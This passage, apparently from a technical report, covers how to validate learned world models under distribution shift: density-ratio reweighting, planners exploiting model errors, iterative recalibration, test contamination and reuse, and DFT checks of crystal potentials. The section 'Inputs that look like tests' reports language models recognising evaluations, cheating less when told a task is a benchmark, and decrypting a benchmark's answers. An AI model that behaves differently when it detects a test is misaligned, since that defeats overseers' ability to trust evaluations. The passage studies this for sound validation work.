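The conditions favored the method. Mittal and Gupta produced the shift by resampling one pool of transitions, so every deployment case had also been available for calibration, and the model faced no region that the test had missed. The shift depended on a single known quantity, which the classifier received as input, so the estimated distribution was within 1 percentage point of the true one. This is good evidence that reweighting works when the ratio is known almost exactly. It doesn't show how well anyone could estimate the ratio between a technician's pushes and a planner's from raw images, which is probably harder.

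### The support condition returns

The density ratio has the filmed density in its denominator. If the planner tries a push that the technician could never have made, the denominator is zero and no finite weight exists. The theorem excludes this case by requiring every deployment question to be possible under the calibration distribution. This support condition has the same form as the one that failed for the training data.

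This time the engineers own the data, so they can film whatever they find missing. They can also design the test so that the condition holds for actions. If the test rig draws its pushes at random from everything the arm can do, with known probabilities, then π_b is never zero and nobody has to estimate it. The state factor is harder to control, because the engineers cannot draw cluttered shelves at random from all the shelves a warehouse will ever contain.

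The condition, taken literally, fails for most planners. A planner that always picks the best push chooses one exact speed and angle from a continuum, and the technician had zero probability of choosing exactly those. The engineers therefore have to add some randomness to the planner or describe questions by coarser features, such as the push's speed and angle.

Coarser features may violate the other assumption, that the features determine the distribution of outcomes. K cancels only if this holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. If "fast push" is the whole description, and deployment has more half-empty parcels than filming did, fast pushes will have different outcomes in the two settings. The weights correct for how often fast pushes occur, not for this difference. Adding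 the parcel's fullness to the description fixes this, but each added feature makes it more likely that some combination of features never occurred during filming.

An estimated ratio can also hide a gap. Mittal and Gupta kept the classifier's output between 0.05 and 0.95, so with balanced samples no weight could exceed 19. Their data contained no gap, and the limit did little harm. If the same limit were used in the warehouse, a push from far outside the filmed range would get a weight of at most 19 and a radius that looks ordinary. Its correct weight is infinite, and the only valid prediction set for it contains every possible outcome.

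It is also not enough for each new question to lie close to a filmed one. Mittal and Gupta give an example where test questions are spread evenly over an interval, while deployment questions fall more often in every second stripe of it. The total variation distance between the two distributions stays the same however narrow the stripes are, even though every deployment question has test questions right beside it. Closeness helps only if the error changes smoothly from one question to the next, which again requires an assumption like the Lipschitz constant of Knuth and colleagues.

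### A planner selects for errors

Speed is a fairly harmless reason for the deployed system's queries to differ from the test queries. Planning is a more serious one, because a planner searches for actions that the model rates highly, and the model may rate an action highly by mistake.

Suppose a planner compares 100 candidate pushes, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being greatly overrated, by enough to look better than every candidate that the model rates correctly. The planner takes the best-looking one. It picks an overrated push whenever there is at least one among the candidates, and the probability of that is

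1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

A held-out test on random candidates would correctly measure an error rate of 1 percent, but the robot would still act on an error in 63 percent of its decisions. Reducing this to 1 percent would require a per-candidate error rate of about one in ten thousand. Searching more candidates increases the risk. The tractor-trailer planner of Kim and colleagues samples 3,840 candidates per decision, and at that number, independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand would lead to an overrated choice 98 percent of the time. Real candidates resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower, and the vehicles in that experiment had no violations. Even without independence, the effect has the same direction, because the search discards underrated actions and keeps overrated ones.

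*Search or Scoring?* (2026) looked for this effect in planners that use visual world models. The planners used the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate actions, keeps the best-rated ones and samples again near them. While the model's errors are small, failures occur because the search never sampled the right action, so more search helps. Once the errors grow, the method picks the actions that the model overrates most, and more search makes this worse. On Metaworld's simulated manipulation tasks, the model never rated the known solution above the planner's own candidates. Two models trained on real-robot data failed in the same way in a simulated kitchen. On another task, storing the models' weights at lower precision turned search failures into rating failures, so compressing a component after testing it is risky.

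*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) analyses failed plans as adversarial examples, inputs that an optimiser has shaped to make a network predict wrongly. Clipping the actions removed only some of these failures. *CriticJEPA* (2026) likewise argues that optimising actions against learned dynamics can favour unfamiliar inputs with wrongly optimistic predictions.

The obvious precaution is to keep the search near familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates around the action that the robot's usual policy would take, and reports that this reduces the exploitation of model errors without eliminating it. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves that, on the candidates a planner samples first, the model's error is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the candidate and training distributions. This bound does not apply directly once the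 planner refines its search, and the robot carries out the refined candidates.

In the example, overrated pushes make up 1 percent of the test and 63 percent of the decisions, so correcting for selection by reweighting would require a weight of about 63 for each overrated push and 0.37 for every other push. A calibration set of 500 pushes would contain about five overrated ones, and its effective sample size would be about 12. The engineers would also have to assign the weights before seeing outcomes, using features that identify overrated pushes. If they had such features, they could have the planner avoid those pushes instead.

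Testing the planner's own choices is more direct. The engineers let it plan, carry out the pushes it selects, and measure the network's error on them. The test then includes the planner's selection, and the result holds for this network together with this planner. But the planner may use the result. If it keeps parcels at least one radius away from the walkway, a new radius leads to new plans, which require predictions about different pushes. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) treats a related loop, in which a model fitted to data helps choose the designs it must then make predictions about.

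### Bounding the effect of each policy update

One way to handle the loop is to calculate how much a change of policy can matter. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car among pedestrians who react to it. Their method works in episodes. The car runs its current policy many times, and conformal prediction turns the observed errors into a radius q. Before the next policy goes into use, the method enlarges the radius to

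r = q + β × (size of the policy change),

where β caps how far any pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's controls. With high probability over the calibration runs, the enlarged radius is valid for a policy that nobody has tried yet.

The new policy depends on r, and r depends on the new policy, so the method has to solve for both together. When a small change in the radius always causes a limited change in the policy, the solution is a formula. In a simulation with six quadcopters, the first radius was a very cautious 8 metres, the measured q was 1.31 metres and the combined sensitivity κ was 0.6. The next radius was

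(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres,

and by the sixth episode it was down to about 1 metre. In the simulated car example, a variant that recalibrated without the β term saw its coverage fall to near zero in the early episodes. The full method stayed at its 90 percent target. The quadcopters are weaker evidence, because every variant kept them free of collisions. The surrounding aircraft had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

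The method needs a safe radius to start from, and the car example used 1,000 runs in every episode. Each episode's guarantee also has a 5 percent chance of resting on an unlucky calibration set, so a union bound over 20 episodes gives no assurance that all 20 guarantees hold together. The proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third. The quadcopter example did not meet this condition, although its radius shrank anyway. β is the hardest item for the warehouse. A half-empty parcel at the shelf edge may stay put after one push and fall after a slightly harder one, and the true value of β is enormous near such a tipping point.

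Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, fix the size of the permitted shift instead. They assume that conditions vary with something observable, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for the current density. They then enlarge the radius enough for the guarantee to hold under every distribution within a set distance of the synthetic one. Someone has to choose that distance, and the generative model is also a learned component, so its accuracy needs evidence too.

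### Recalibrating after each update

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, do not use β. They run the policy, recalibrate on the resulting data, update the policy with the new radius, and repeat until the radius stops changing. At that point the policy produces the same distribution used to calibrate the radius, so the ordinary guarantee applies. They prove that the process converges if any change in the distribution leads, through the radius, to a smaller change in the next distribution.

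In their simulations with three vehicles that all reacted to one another, calibrating only once, on 1,000 trajectories, missed 40.4 percent of positions against a target of 10 percent. Spreading the same 1,000 trajectories over four rounds of calibration reduced this to 11.0 percent, and also retraining the predictor in each round reduced it to 7.1 percent. Stale calibration can also make the car too cautious. With two vehicles, a single calibration missed only 0.3 percent of positions where 15 percent was allowed, and the car sometimes got stuck. The run that missed 40.4 percent of positions had collisions in only 2.3 percent of trials.

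Two of these results are discouraging for a downloaded component. The version that left the predictor unchanged ended slightly above its target, and when Binny and Dixit ran it for more rounds, its prediction sets moved away from the stable point and began to change again. Until the process converges, the robot runs policies that have no guarantee. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a warehouse the walkway would need to be empty during the early rounds. Methods that adjust the radius continuously during operation avoid separate rounds, but they generally guarantee the right coverage only as an average over time.

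### Certifying from unlabelled questions

Unlike recalibration, which needs fresh outcomes from every new policy, testable learning with distribution shift needs only the new questions. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a learner that receives questions with answers from one distribution and questions without answers from another. In the warehouse, these would be the filmed pushes and the planner's proposals. The learner must either reject or output a classifier with low error on the second distribution. It must accept with high probability whenever the two distributions of questions coincide, so it cannot simply reject everything.

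Their most general algorithm compares *moments*, the average values of products of up to k input coordinates. It rejects if any moment of the new questions differs too much from the same moment under the first distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the answered questions. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the old questions also nearly agree on the new ones. The guarantee extends to any function that fits tightly between two low-degree polynomials.

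The theory covers these classes of function:

- halfspaces, which classify a point by the side of a flat boundary on which it lies, and intersections of several halfspaces
- decision trees
- logical formulas of small size and depth
- neural networks of fixed depth with Lipschitz activation functions, which Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, added for numerical predictions

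The new questions may come from any distribution, but the answered questions must follow a well-behaved one for the first three classes, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, and one without heavy tails for the networks. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For general Lipschitz networks, the stated time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For some natural classes, such as convex sets, every algorithm of this kind needs time exponential in the number of dimensions. Camera images are far too large for this to be practical, since the products of two coordinates alone number about 400 billion.

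Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that efficient learning requires assumptions about the first distribution, even for halfspaces. They also prove that, without such assumptions, an algorithm that rejects whole batches of questions can be converted efficiently into one that rejects single questions. The second kind would be much more useful to a planner, which could drop one doubtful push and keep working.

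Another obstacle is that these algorithms train their own predictor. The proofs rely on how the polynomial was learned from the data, so they don't cover a downloaded network. The engineers may be able to get around this by using the filmed pushes to learn a simple rule that predicts when the network will be wrong. The network's error rate in deployment is then at most the share of questions the rule flags plus the rule's own error rate. The engineers can count the flags without knowing any outcomes, and the theory would bound the rule's error rate. But the network's failures would have to follow a pattern that can be described in a handful of features and is simple enough for one of the classes above.

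### Why some assumption has to link the two settings

If the cleaners switch to a new floor polish that the camera cannot see, and parcels now slide twice as far, the images and planned pushes still have the same distribution as before. A testable learner must therefore accept, and its predictions will be wrong. No other algorithm could do better, because the change of polish does not affect the unlabelled data.

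The theory measures this by λ, the smallest total of old and new error that any single function in the class can achieve. If one rule errs on 1 percent of the filmed pushes and 4 percent of the deployed ones, and no other rule has a lower total, λ is 5 percent. If every correct answer flips between the two settings, a rule that answers a question correctly in one setting gets it wrong in the other, so λ is 100 percent. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that any guarantee of this kind must depend on λ to some extent. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the bound on the deployment error to λ plus a measure of how far the questions have shifted, plus a small constant, whereas earlier bounds also added the best error achievable on the old data. The shift in the questions can be measured without answers, but λ generally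 cannot, and Stavropoulos notes that a meaningful guarantee needs some control over λ.

The other methods make the same kind of assumption. Reweighting assumes that K is unchanged, but the new polish changes K. The policy-update bound assumes that outcomes move by at most β when the policy changes, but the polish changes them even when the policy stays the same. Recalibration would detect the effect of the polish because it collects new outcomes, but only after the robot had pushed some parcels across the polished surface.

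With a strong enough assumption, a guarantee can hold even without overlap. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that guarantee individual predictions under any shift, provided that the true function belongs to a known class. Such a learner answers only where all the functions in the class that fit the data agree. Suppose the engineers know that a carton falls exactly when it overhangs the shelf by more than some fixed distance, and they have seen one stay at 8 centimetres and another fall at 12. The learner can then guarantee that a carton overhanging by 30 centimetres will fall, although nobody has tested anything near 30. Between 8 and 12 it has to abstain. The known form of the law substitutes for the missing test data, as it does in the hand-written parts of the world model, but the engineers have no such law for the errors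 of a downloaded video network.

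## Whether the test was a fair sample: leaked data, reused data and recognised tests

Every bound so far requires test cases that the network did not learn from. The warehouse engineers know their own footage qualifies, because they downloaded the network before they filmed. But filming thousands of pushes is expensive, and public collections of robot video are free. An engineer who tests on one of these needs to know whether the developer trained on it too. Without access to the training data, nobody outside the company can show that a public test set was held out, just as they could not make the argument from support.

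Suppose the network has memorised 40 percent of a public test set and errs on 10 percent of cases that are new to it. It gets the memorised cases right, so the measured error rate is 0.6 × 10 = 6 percent. With 60 errors in 1,000 cases, the engineers would state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 7.4 percent. A larger test from the same collection would only move this bound closer to 6 percent. If the memorised share is m, the error rate on new cases is the measured rate divided by 1 − m. Nobody knows m, so a measured 6 percent is compatible with any error rate on new cases from 6 to 100 percent.

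Memorised calibration cases also make prediction sets too small. Suppose a network has memorised 400 of 999 calibration cases and predicts those 400 exactly. For 90 percent coverage, the radius is the 900th smallest error, which is the 500th smallest among the 599 cases it hasn't memorised. The actual coverage for a new question is therefore 500/600, or 83.3 percent. Exchangeability fails because the network has memorised 400 of the calibration cases but not the new question.

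### How much test data has already served for training

Time-series foundation models forecast quantities such as electricity demand or road traffic after training on large collections of past measurements. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 such models. Only 6 percent of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. That leaves very few datasets on which anyone could fairly compare all 22, though a dataset that one model trained on may still be a fair test of another. Matching dataset names isn't enough to find the overlaps, because repositories rename, rescale and resample the same data.

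Even a small overlap between training and evaluation data can matter a lot. Meyer and colleagues report a comparison of two versions of a model called Moirai, one trained on 0.1 percent of the evaluation data and the other on none of it. The first version's average percentage error was 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones. Its advantage was 4 points for the smallest network and 34 for the largest. The two versions had different training corpora overall, so part of the gap may have other causes, but memorisation would explain why the gap grows with network size.

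Information about the test data can also leak into training when the two share no data points. Meyer and colleagues compared two models that forecast metro ridership in Madrid without having seen any metro data. One had trained on bus, train and road traffic up to the start of the test period, and the other on the same series through to its end. The second had a 43 percent lower error, because whatever affected the buses also affected the metro. They then tested a case where only a few of the training series were closely related to the test series. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index during the crash of early 2020. When the data for the seven indices ran through 2020 instead of stopping in 2019, the average error up to 1 May fell from about 217 to 190 index points, and eight of ten runs improved. This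 is one crash and one small network, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere. A robot test video could leak in the same way if the developer had trained on footage of the same push from a second camera.

Benchmark organisers mostly rely on developers to declare such overlaps. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, calls this standard practice and describes automatic detection as an open research problem. But an auditor can sometimes prove contamination without the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability a language model gives to the test questions in their published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled versions. A model that never saw the test file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability. It would rank the published order above all of 99 random shuffles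 only one time in a hundred. The method worked on test sets of only 1,000 examples, and an audit of four public models found little evidence of pervasive contamination. However, a model that saw the cases reworded or in another order can pass. The engineers could not use this method on the parcel network, because it outputs positions and gives no probability for a list of test cases.

### Language models tested on the past

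Researchers who test language models as forecasters usually can't wait for events to happen, so they backtest, asking about past events that the training data should not cover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how answers can leak into these tests. A question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can only appear in a 2025 test if the answer is no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published benchmark, and at least 10 percent in another, had answers that followed from the test date. Search engines restricted to earlier dates also returned pages containing later information. Stated training cutoffs are unreliable too, because developers publish them to inform users, not as a guarantee.

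The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied the same comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five failed the check, although none could have memorised an answer. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, so their scores can fall on later questions even when nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this decline from leakage, however many questions there are.

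Zhang and Stadie also planted leaks to measure their effect. They trained two copies of an open model on 95 million tokens of text each, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the documents stated the outcomes for one and omitted them for the other. The copies did equally well on questions without planted documents. With 64 documents per question, the informed copy's mean squared error was lower by 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its advantage was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth.

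A simple formula explains much of this. If memory moves a prediction a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error, and the squared error falls by a share

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Half-remembering an outcome therefore removes 75 percent of the squared error. In the parcel test it would turn a miss of ten centimetres into one of five, which passes. The gain is largest where the honest error is largest, so leakage would flatter the network most on the difficult pushes at the shelf edge. (On the very hardest questions the formula predicted more than the experiment showed.)

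To measure leakage in a real model, an auditor needs information from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with two that were nearly clean in the relevant period, and looked for a jump in the score difference at each model's cutoff. They found no significant jump, but the comparison could detect only effects above about 0.05 to 0.11, so it could have missed a leak as large as the planted one. A second comparison used forecasts that an archive had recorded before the events, and one of the four models, GPT-5.5, showed a jump at its documented cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a more direct probe for models that read central-bank statements. The probe gives the model only a date and asks for an outcome it could know only from later text.

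### Choosing on the test set

Engineers can spoil a clean test set by using it to choose a network. Suppose they download 20 networks, run all of them on the same 299 filmed pushes and keep one that makes no errors. A network with an error rate just above 1 percent passes this test about 5 percent of the time. If all 20 are that bad and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

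The correction is easy if the engineers fix the k candidates before they see any results. By the union bound, each candidate gets a share δ/k of the permitted failure probability, and the zero-failure test for an error rate p requires

n ≥ ln(k/δ) / −ln(1 − p).

At 95 percent confidence and an error rate of 1 percent, this is 597 pushes for 20 candidates and 986 for a thousand. Each prompt, alarm threshold or other setting the engineers try counts as a candidate, even if they drop it. The choice of test data needs the same care. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46 percent of the forecasting models could be made to look like the best available by choosing which four test sets to use. According to Fortune (2026), re-running evaluations under different conditions to maximise scores is a known practice in the AI industry.

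This correction no longer works when each candidate depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was above 63 percent.

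Dwork and colleagues bound the damage from reusing test data by counting how much the analyst has learned from it. If the earlier answers amount to b bits, they can lead to at most 2^b different next steps. Twenty rounds of "pass" or "fail" therefore allow about a million candidates in total, and the formula above gives 1,678 pushes. If the engineers stop at the first pass, 597 pushes are enough, because every earlier attempt must have failed and the whole sequence of 20 candidates is therefore fixed in advance. This holds only if the engineers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Watching the footage of the failed pushes gives them far more than one bit.

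For analysts who need more than that, Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, an algorithm through which the analyst queries the held-out data. It compares a candidate's average score on the training set with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

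The warehouse engineers have no training set, but the proof also works with another source of first estimates, such as a second batch of footage. The theorem's large constants are a bigger obstacle. For 100 candidates, a tolerance of five percentage points, 95 percent confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out cases, compared with about 1,660 if the candidates are fixed in advance. In their own experiment, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires, and the algorithm still prevented the overfitting. For the engineers, it is almost certainly cheaper to tune on one batch of footage and film another for the final test.

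### Inputs that look like tests

A world model can also contain a language model, for example to predict how a warehouse worker will react to a spoken warning. If the language model behaves differently when an input looks like a test, it has two error rates, perhaps 1 percent on inputs that look like tests and 8 percent on the rest. Fresh test cases that all look like tests will measure the first rate accurately but not the second. If no input in deployment looks like a test, the test cases and deployment inputs are not exchangeable, and reweighting the test results cannot correct for this because the density ratio for deployment inputs is infinite.

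Current language models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 models on 746 transcripts from both settings. Given one of each at random, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat these results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

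Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes its behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a wrong description of the purpose lowered the success rate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment in which adding one line that called the task a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

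Developers' own reports don't settle whether a test was a fair sample. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a rising rate of test awareness but gives little estimate of how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

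All of this concerns models that act or hold conversations. A language model that only predicts may be much less affected, though that is a guess. Since the gap can go either way, the engineers can't assume that a test result errs on the safe side. The parcel network can have a similar problem without any notion of a test. If the engineers film the test cases under studio lamps, the lighting makes them all look different from real use, but they can fix that by filming in the warehouse.

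### What fresh, private and registered tests can fix

Testing on data from after the model was trained gives the best protection against leakage. Paleka and colleagues recommend the model's release date as the cutoff, because most developers do not change the weights after release. Meyer and colleagues require every test observation to be later than the latest training data of any model in the comparison, which also stops leakage through correlated series. Developers of AI weather models can likewise test on later years. A new version of a model may have trained on the old test data, so *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) proposes a benchmark that can be updated automatically. Later data do not prevent people from reusing a test or models from recognising it, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that strict timing does not make the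 questions realistic.

Engineers can generate new cases immediately and use a fresh batch for every decision, which avoids both reuse and exact copies in the training data. But generated cases are less realistic. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of the questions in one dataset built from news reports were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers got over 80 percent of its yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts. Generated cases may also be easier to recognise as tests.

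A private test set stays out of future training data, and its owner can limit how often people use it. However, according to *fev-bench*, researchers cannot see where their model fails. This is unavoidable, because they could use those details to fit the model to the test. The test set also stops being private when someone sends its cases to a model on the developer's servers. Keeping a test set private does not always prevent answers from leaking during the test either. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

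Registering predictions in advance deals with both leakage and reuse. The engineers fix the network, the error threshold and the number of cases, store dated predictions of outcomes that do not exist yet, and score them later. Nobody can have trained on those outcomes, and nobody can switch to a more flattering analysis afterwards. The archived forecasts that exposed the jump in GPT-5.5 had the first of these advantages, and researchers can register a test of materials screening in much the same way. The main drawback is the wait, which is months for economic forecasts but about a second for a parcel.

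These measures prevent recognition only if the test questions come from real use. In the warehouse, the engineers could run the network alongside the technician for a few weeks and record its prediction just before each push, without acting on it. Because the questions would come from ordinary work, a language model in the system would have nothing to recognise as a test, provided that its prompt stays the same once the predictions are used. But the results would cover pushes chosen by the technician, so before the planner takes over, the engineers would have to reweight them or test the pushes the planner chooses.

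## Tests against a trusted simulator: predicted crystals checked by quantum calculations

Running the parcel network alongside the technician tests it only on pushes that come up in ordinary work. A half-empty parcel may tip over the walkway twice a year, and staging that with people below would be dangerous. A trusted simulator removes this limit. The tester chooses a question, spends computing time on the simulation and compares its answer with the component's. The tester can therefore deliberately extend the validation domain towards rare or dangerous cases.

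The resulting guarantee is relative to the simulator. For any one distribution of questions,

P(network wrong about the world) ≤ P(network differs from simulator) + P(simulator wrong about the world).

Tolerances add in the same way. If the network is within three centimetres of the simulator, and the simulator is within two centimetres of the real parcel, the network is within five centimetres of the parcel. More simulated tests give a better estimate of the gap between network and simulator, but they don't change the gap between simulator and parcel. If the simulator gets 1 percent of questions wrong, a network that matches it perfectly gets the same 1 percent wrong.

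The warehouse engineers lack a trusted simulator for the cases that worry them most because they don't have good equations for half-empty parcels. Materials scientists do have a trusted simulator, since they can check predicted crystals with quantum calculations.

### Potentials, density-functional theory and stable crystals

An *interatomic potential* is a function that calculates the total energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. The forces on the atoms follow from how that energy changes as they move, so a program can use a potential to predict how a material rearranges itself. Machine-learned potentials add up a learned contribution from each atom, which depends on the atom's neighbours. Their training labels come from *density-functional theory* (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that calculates energy from the electron density. "Universal" potentials cover much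 of the periodic table, and many users download them and run them unchanged, as the engineers do with the parcel network. DFT is orders of magnitude slower, but a tester can run it on any crystal that is small enough.

A common question is whether a proposed crystal would be stable, meaning that no mixture of other phases with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose the pure elements A and B have energy zero and the known compound AB has an energy of −200 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A proposed crystal A₃B competes with a mixture of A and AB, which has an energy of −100 meV per atom, so A₃B is stable at −110 but not at −80. An error of −25 meV per atom would change −80 to −105 and make the unstable crystal appear stable. The lowest achievable energies, plotted against composition, form the *convex hull*, and a crystal's height above it is its hull distance.

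### When the candidates change

In *CrystalJev*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well conformal guarantees carry over to new candidate crystals. They froze a potential, ran it once on each proposed crystal, and trained a small classifier to turn the potential's internal features into a probability that DFT would find the crystal stable. Much of their work uses Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark with 215,488 distinct candidates generated in five rounds by swapping elements in crystals. According to DFT, 15.5 percent of these are stable against the hull of the Materials Project, a large database of known phases.

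In one experiment, the classifier was trained and calibrated on Materials Project crystals, with features from the MACE-MP-0 potential. On candidates from later rounds, prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time did so only 87 percent of the time. Calibrating on a random sample of the candidates brought this back to 90 percent.

The change of population that produced a shortfall of only three points can do more damage to a particular decision. A screen calibrated on Materials Project crystals to discard at most 1 percent of the stable candidates discarded 19 percent of them in the new population. Because stable crystals are rare, the stable ones discarded were only about 3 percent of all candidates, so the loss hardly shows in an average over the whole pool.

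Researchers also want a shortlist with few unstable crystals on it. The *false-discovery rate* is the expected share of such mistakes, and *conformal selection* controls it as follows:

1. For each candidate, count the unstable calibration crystals that scored at least as high. Add one and divide by n + 1, where n is the size of the calibration set. Call the result p.
2. Sort the N candidates by p, smallest first.
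3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p is at most q × k/N, and put the first k candidates on the shortlist.

If calibration crystals and candidates are exchangeable, the false-discovery rate is at most q. Kang and colleagues calibrated on the first two rounds of the benchmark, selected candidates from the last two, and set q to 10 percent. Of the 25 potentials trained only on data derived from the Materials Project, 20 exceeded that limit. Most exceeded it by a few percentage points, but CHGNet reached 18 percent.

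Reweighting the calibration set by an estimated density ratio made this worse. Over repeated random draws, the number of potentials significantly above the target rose from 8 to 15. Reweighting worked for Mittal and Gupta when the shift depended on one known quantity. Here a classifier estimated the ratio from chemical composition and the model's prediction, and it only partly distinguished the rounds. According to Kang and colleagues, such weights add variance instead of removing bias.

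New labels did restore control. With 100 to 500 randomly chosen crystals from the later rounds as the calibration set, all 25 potentials met the target. The price was a shorter list:

| Calibration set | Median false-discovery rate (target 10%) | Share of stable candidates found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early rounds | 10% | 48% |
| 100 new labels | 2% | 9% |
| 200 new labels | 5% | 20% |
| 500 new labels | 7% | 34% |

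Adding 100 new labels to the old calibration set did not help, and 8 potentials still exceeded the target. The old crystals outnumbered the new ones, so the mixture still represented the wrong population. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect for MACE-MP-0. Conformal calibration worked best when the calibration data came from the same dataset as the test data, and adding a second dataset made it less accurate.

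### A registered test on 2,100 new calculations

Another weakness of the benchmark is its overlap with Alexandria, a database that supplies training data for the newest potentials. Kang and colleagues found that 99.4 percent of the benchmark's distinct candidates have a structural counterpart in Alexandria. Some training sets derived from the database leave out structures that resemble the benchmark's, but one potential, ORB-v3, was trained on Alexandria directly.

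They therefore generated 8,000 new candidates by substituting ions in known crystals, and kept only compositions absent from the Materials Project and the benchmark. Of these, 83 percent had no counterpart in Alexandria. Before each batch of DFT calculations, they fixed the forecasts and the analysis plan and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files. (They published the fingerprints only after the main results were in, so outsiders have to take the order of events on trust.)

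The 2,100 calculations covered two random samples, of 600 and 1,400 candidates, and the 100 candidates that ORB-v3 ranked highest among those remaining after the first sample. In the random samples, 1,984 calculations gave a label, and 113 of those crystals, or 5.7 percent, were stable. The forecasts based on each of the eight potentials were too high, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. The forecast was 133 stable crystals with ORB-v3 and 157 with MACE-MP-0.

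The forecasts were much more reliable for ranking crystals than for estimating the probability that each was stable. Given one stable and one unstable crystal, they assigned the stable one the higher probability 93 to 97 percent of the time. The miscalibration matters little to a laboratory that only wants to compute the best candidates first, but one that used the probabilities to predict how many crystals were stable would overestimate the number by 16 to 39 percent. Memorisation does not explain the overestimate, because the forecasts were also 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points too high for the 1,635 crystals without a counterpart in Alexandria.

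### Changed crystals or changed calculations

The crystals were new, and Kang and colleagues had also computed their energies with a later release of the files that represent the inner electrons of each element. Changing the release shifts every energy, so they had corrected for it with one constant per element. If the correction was slightly off, stable crystals could look unstable and the forecasts would look too high.

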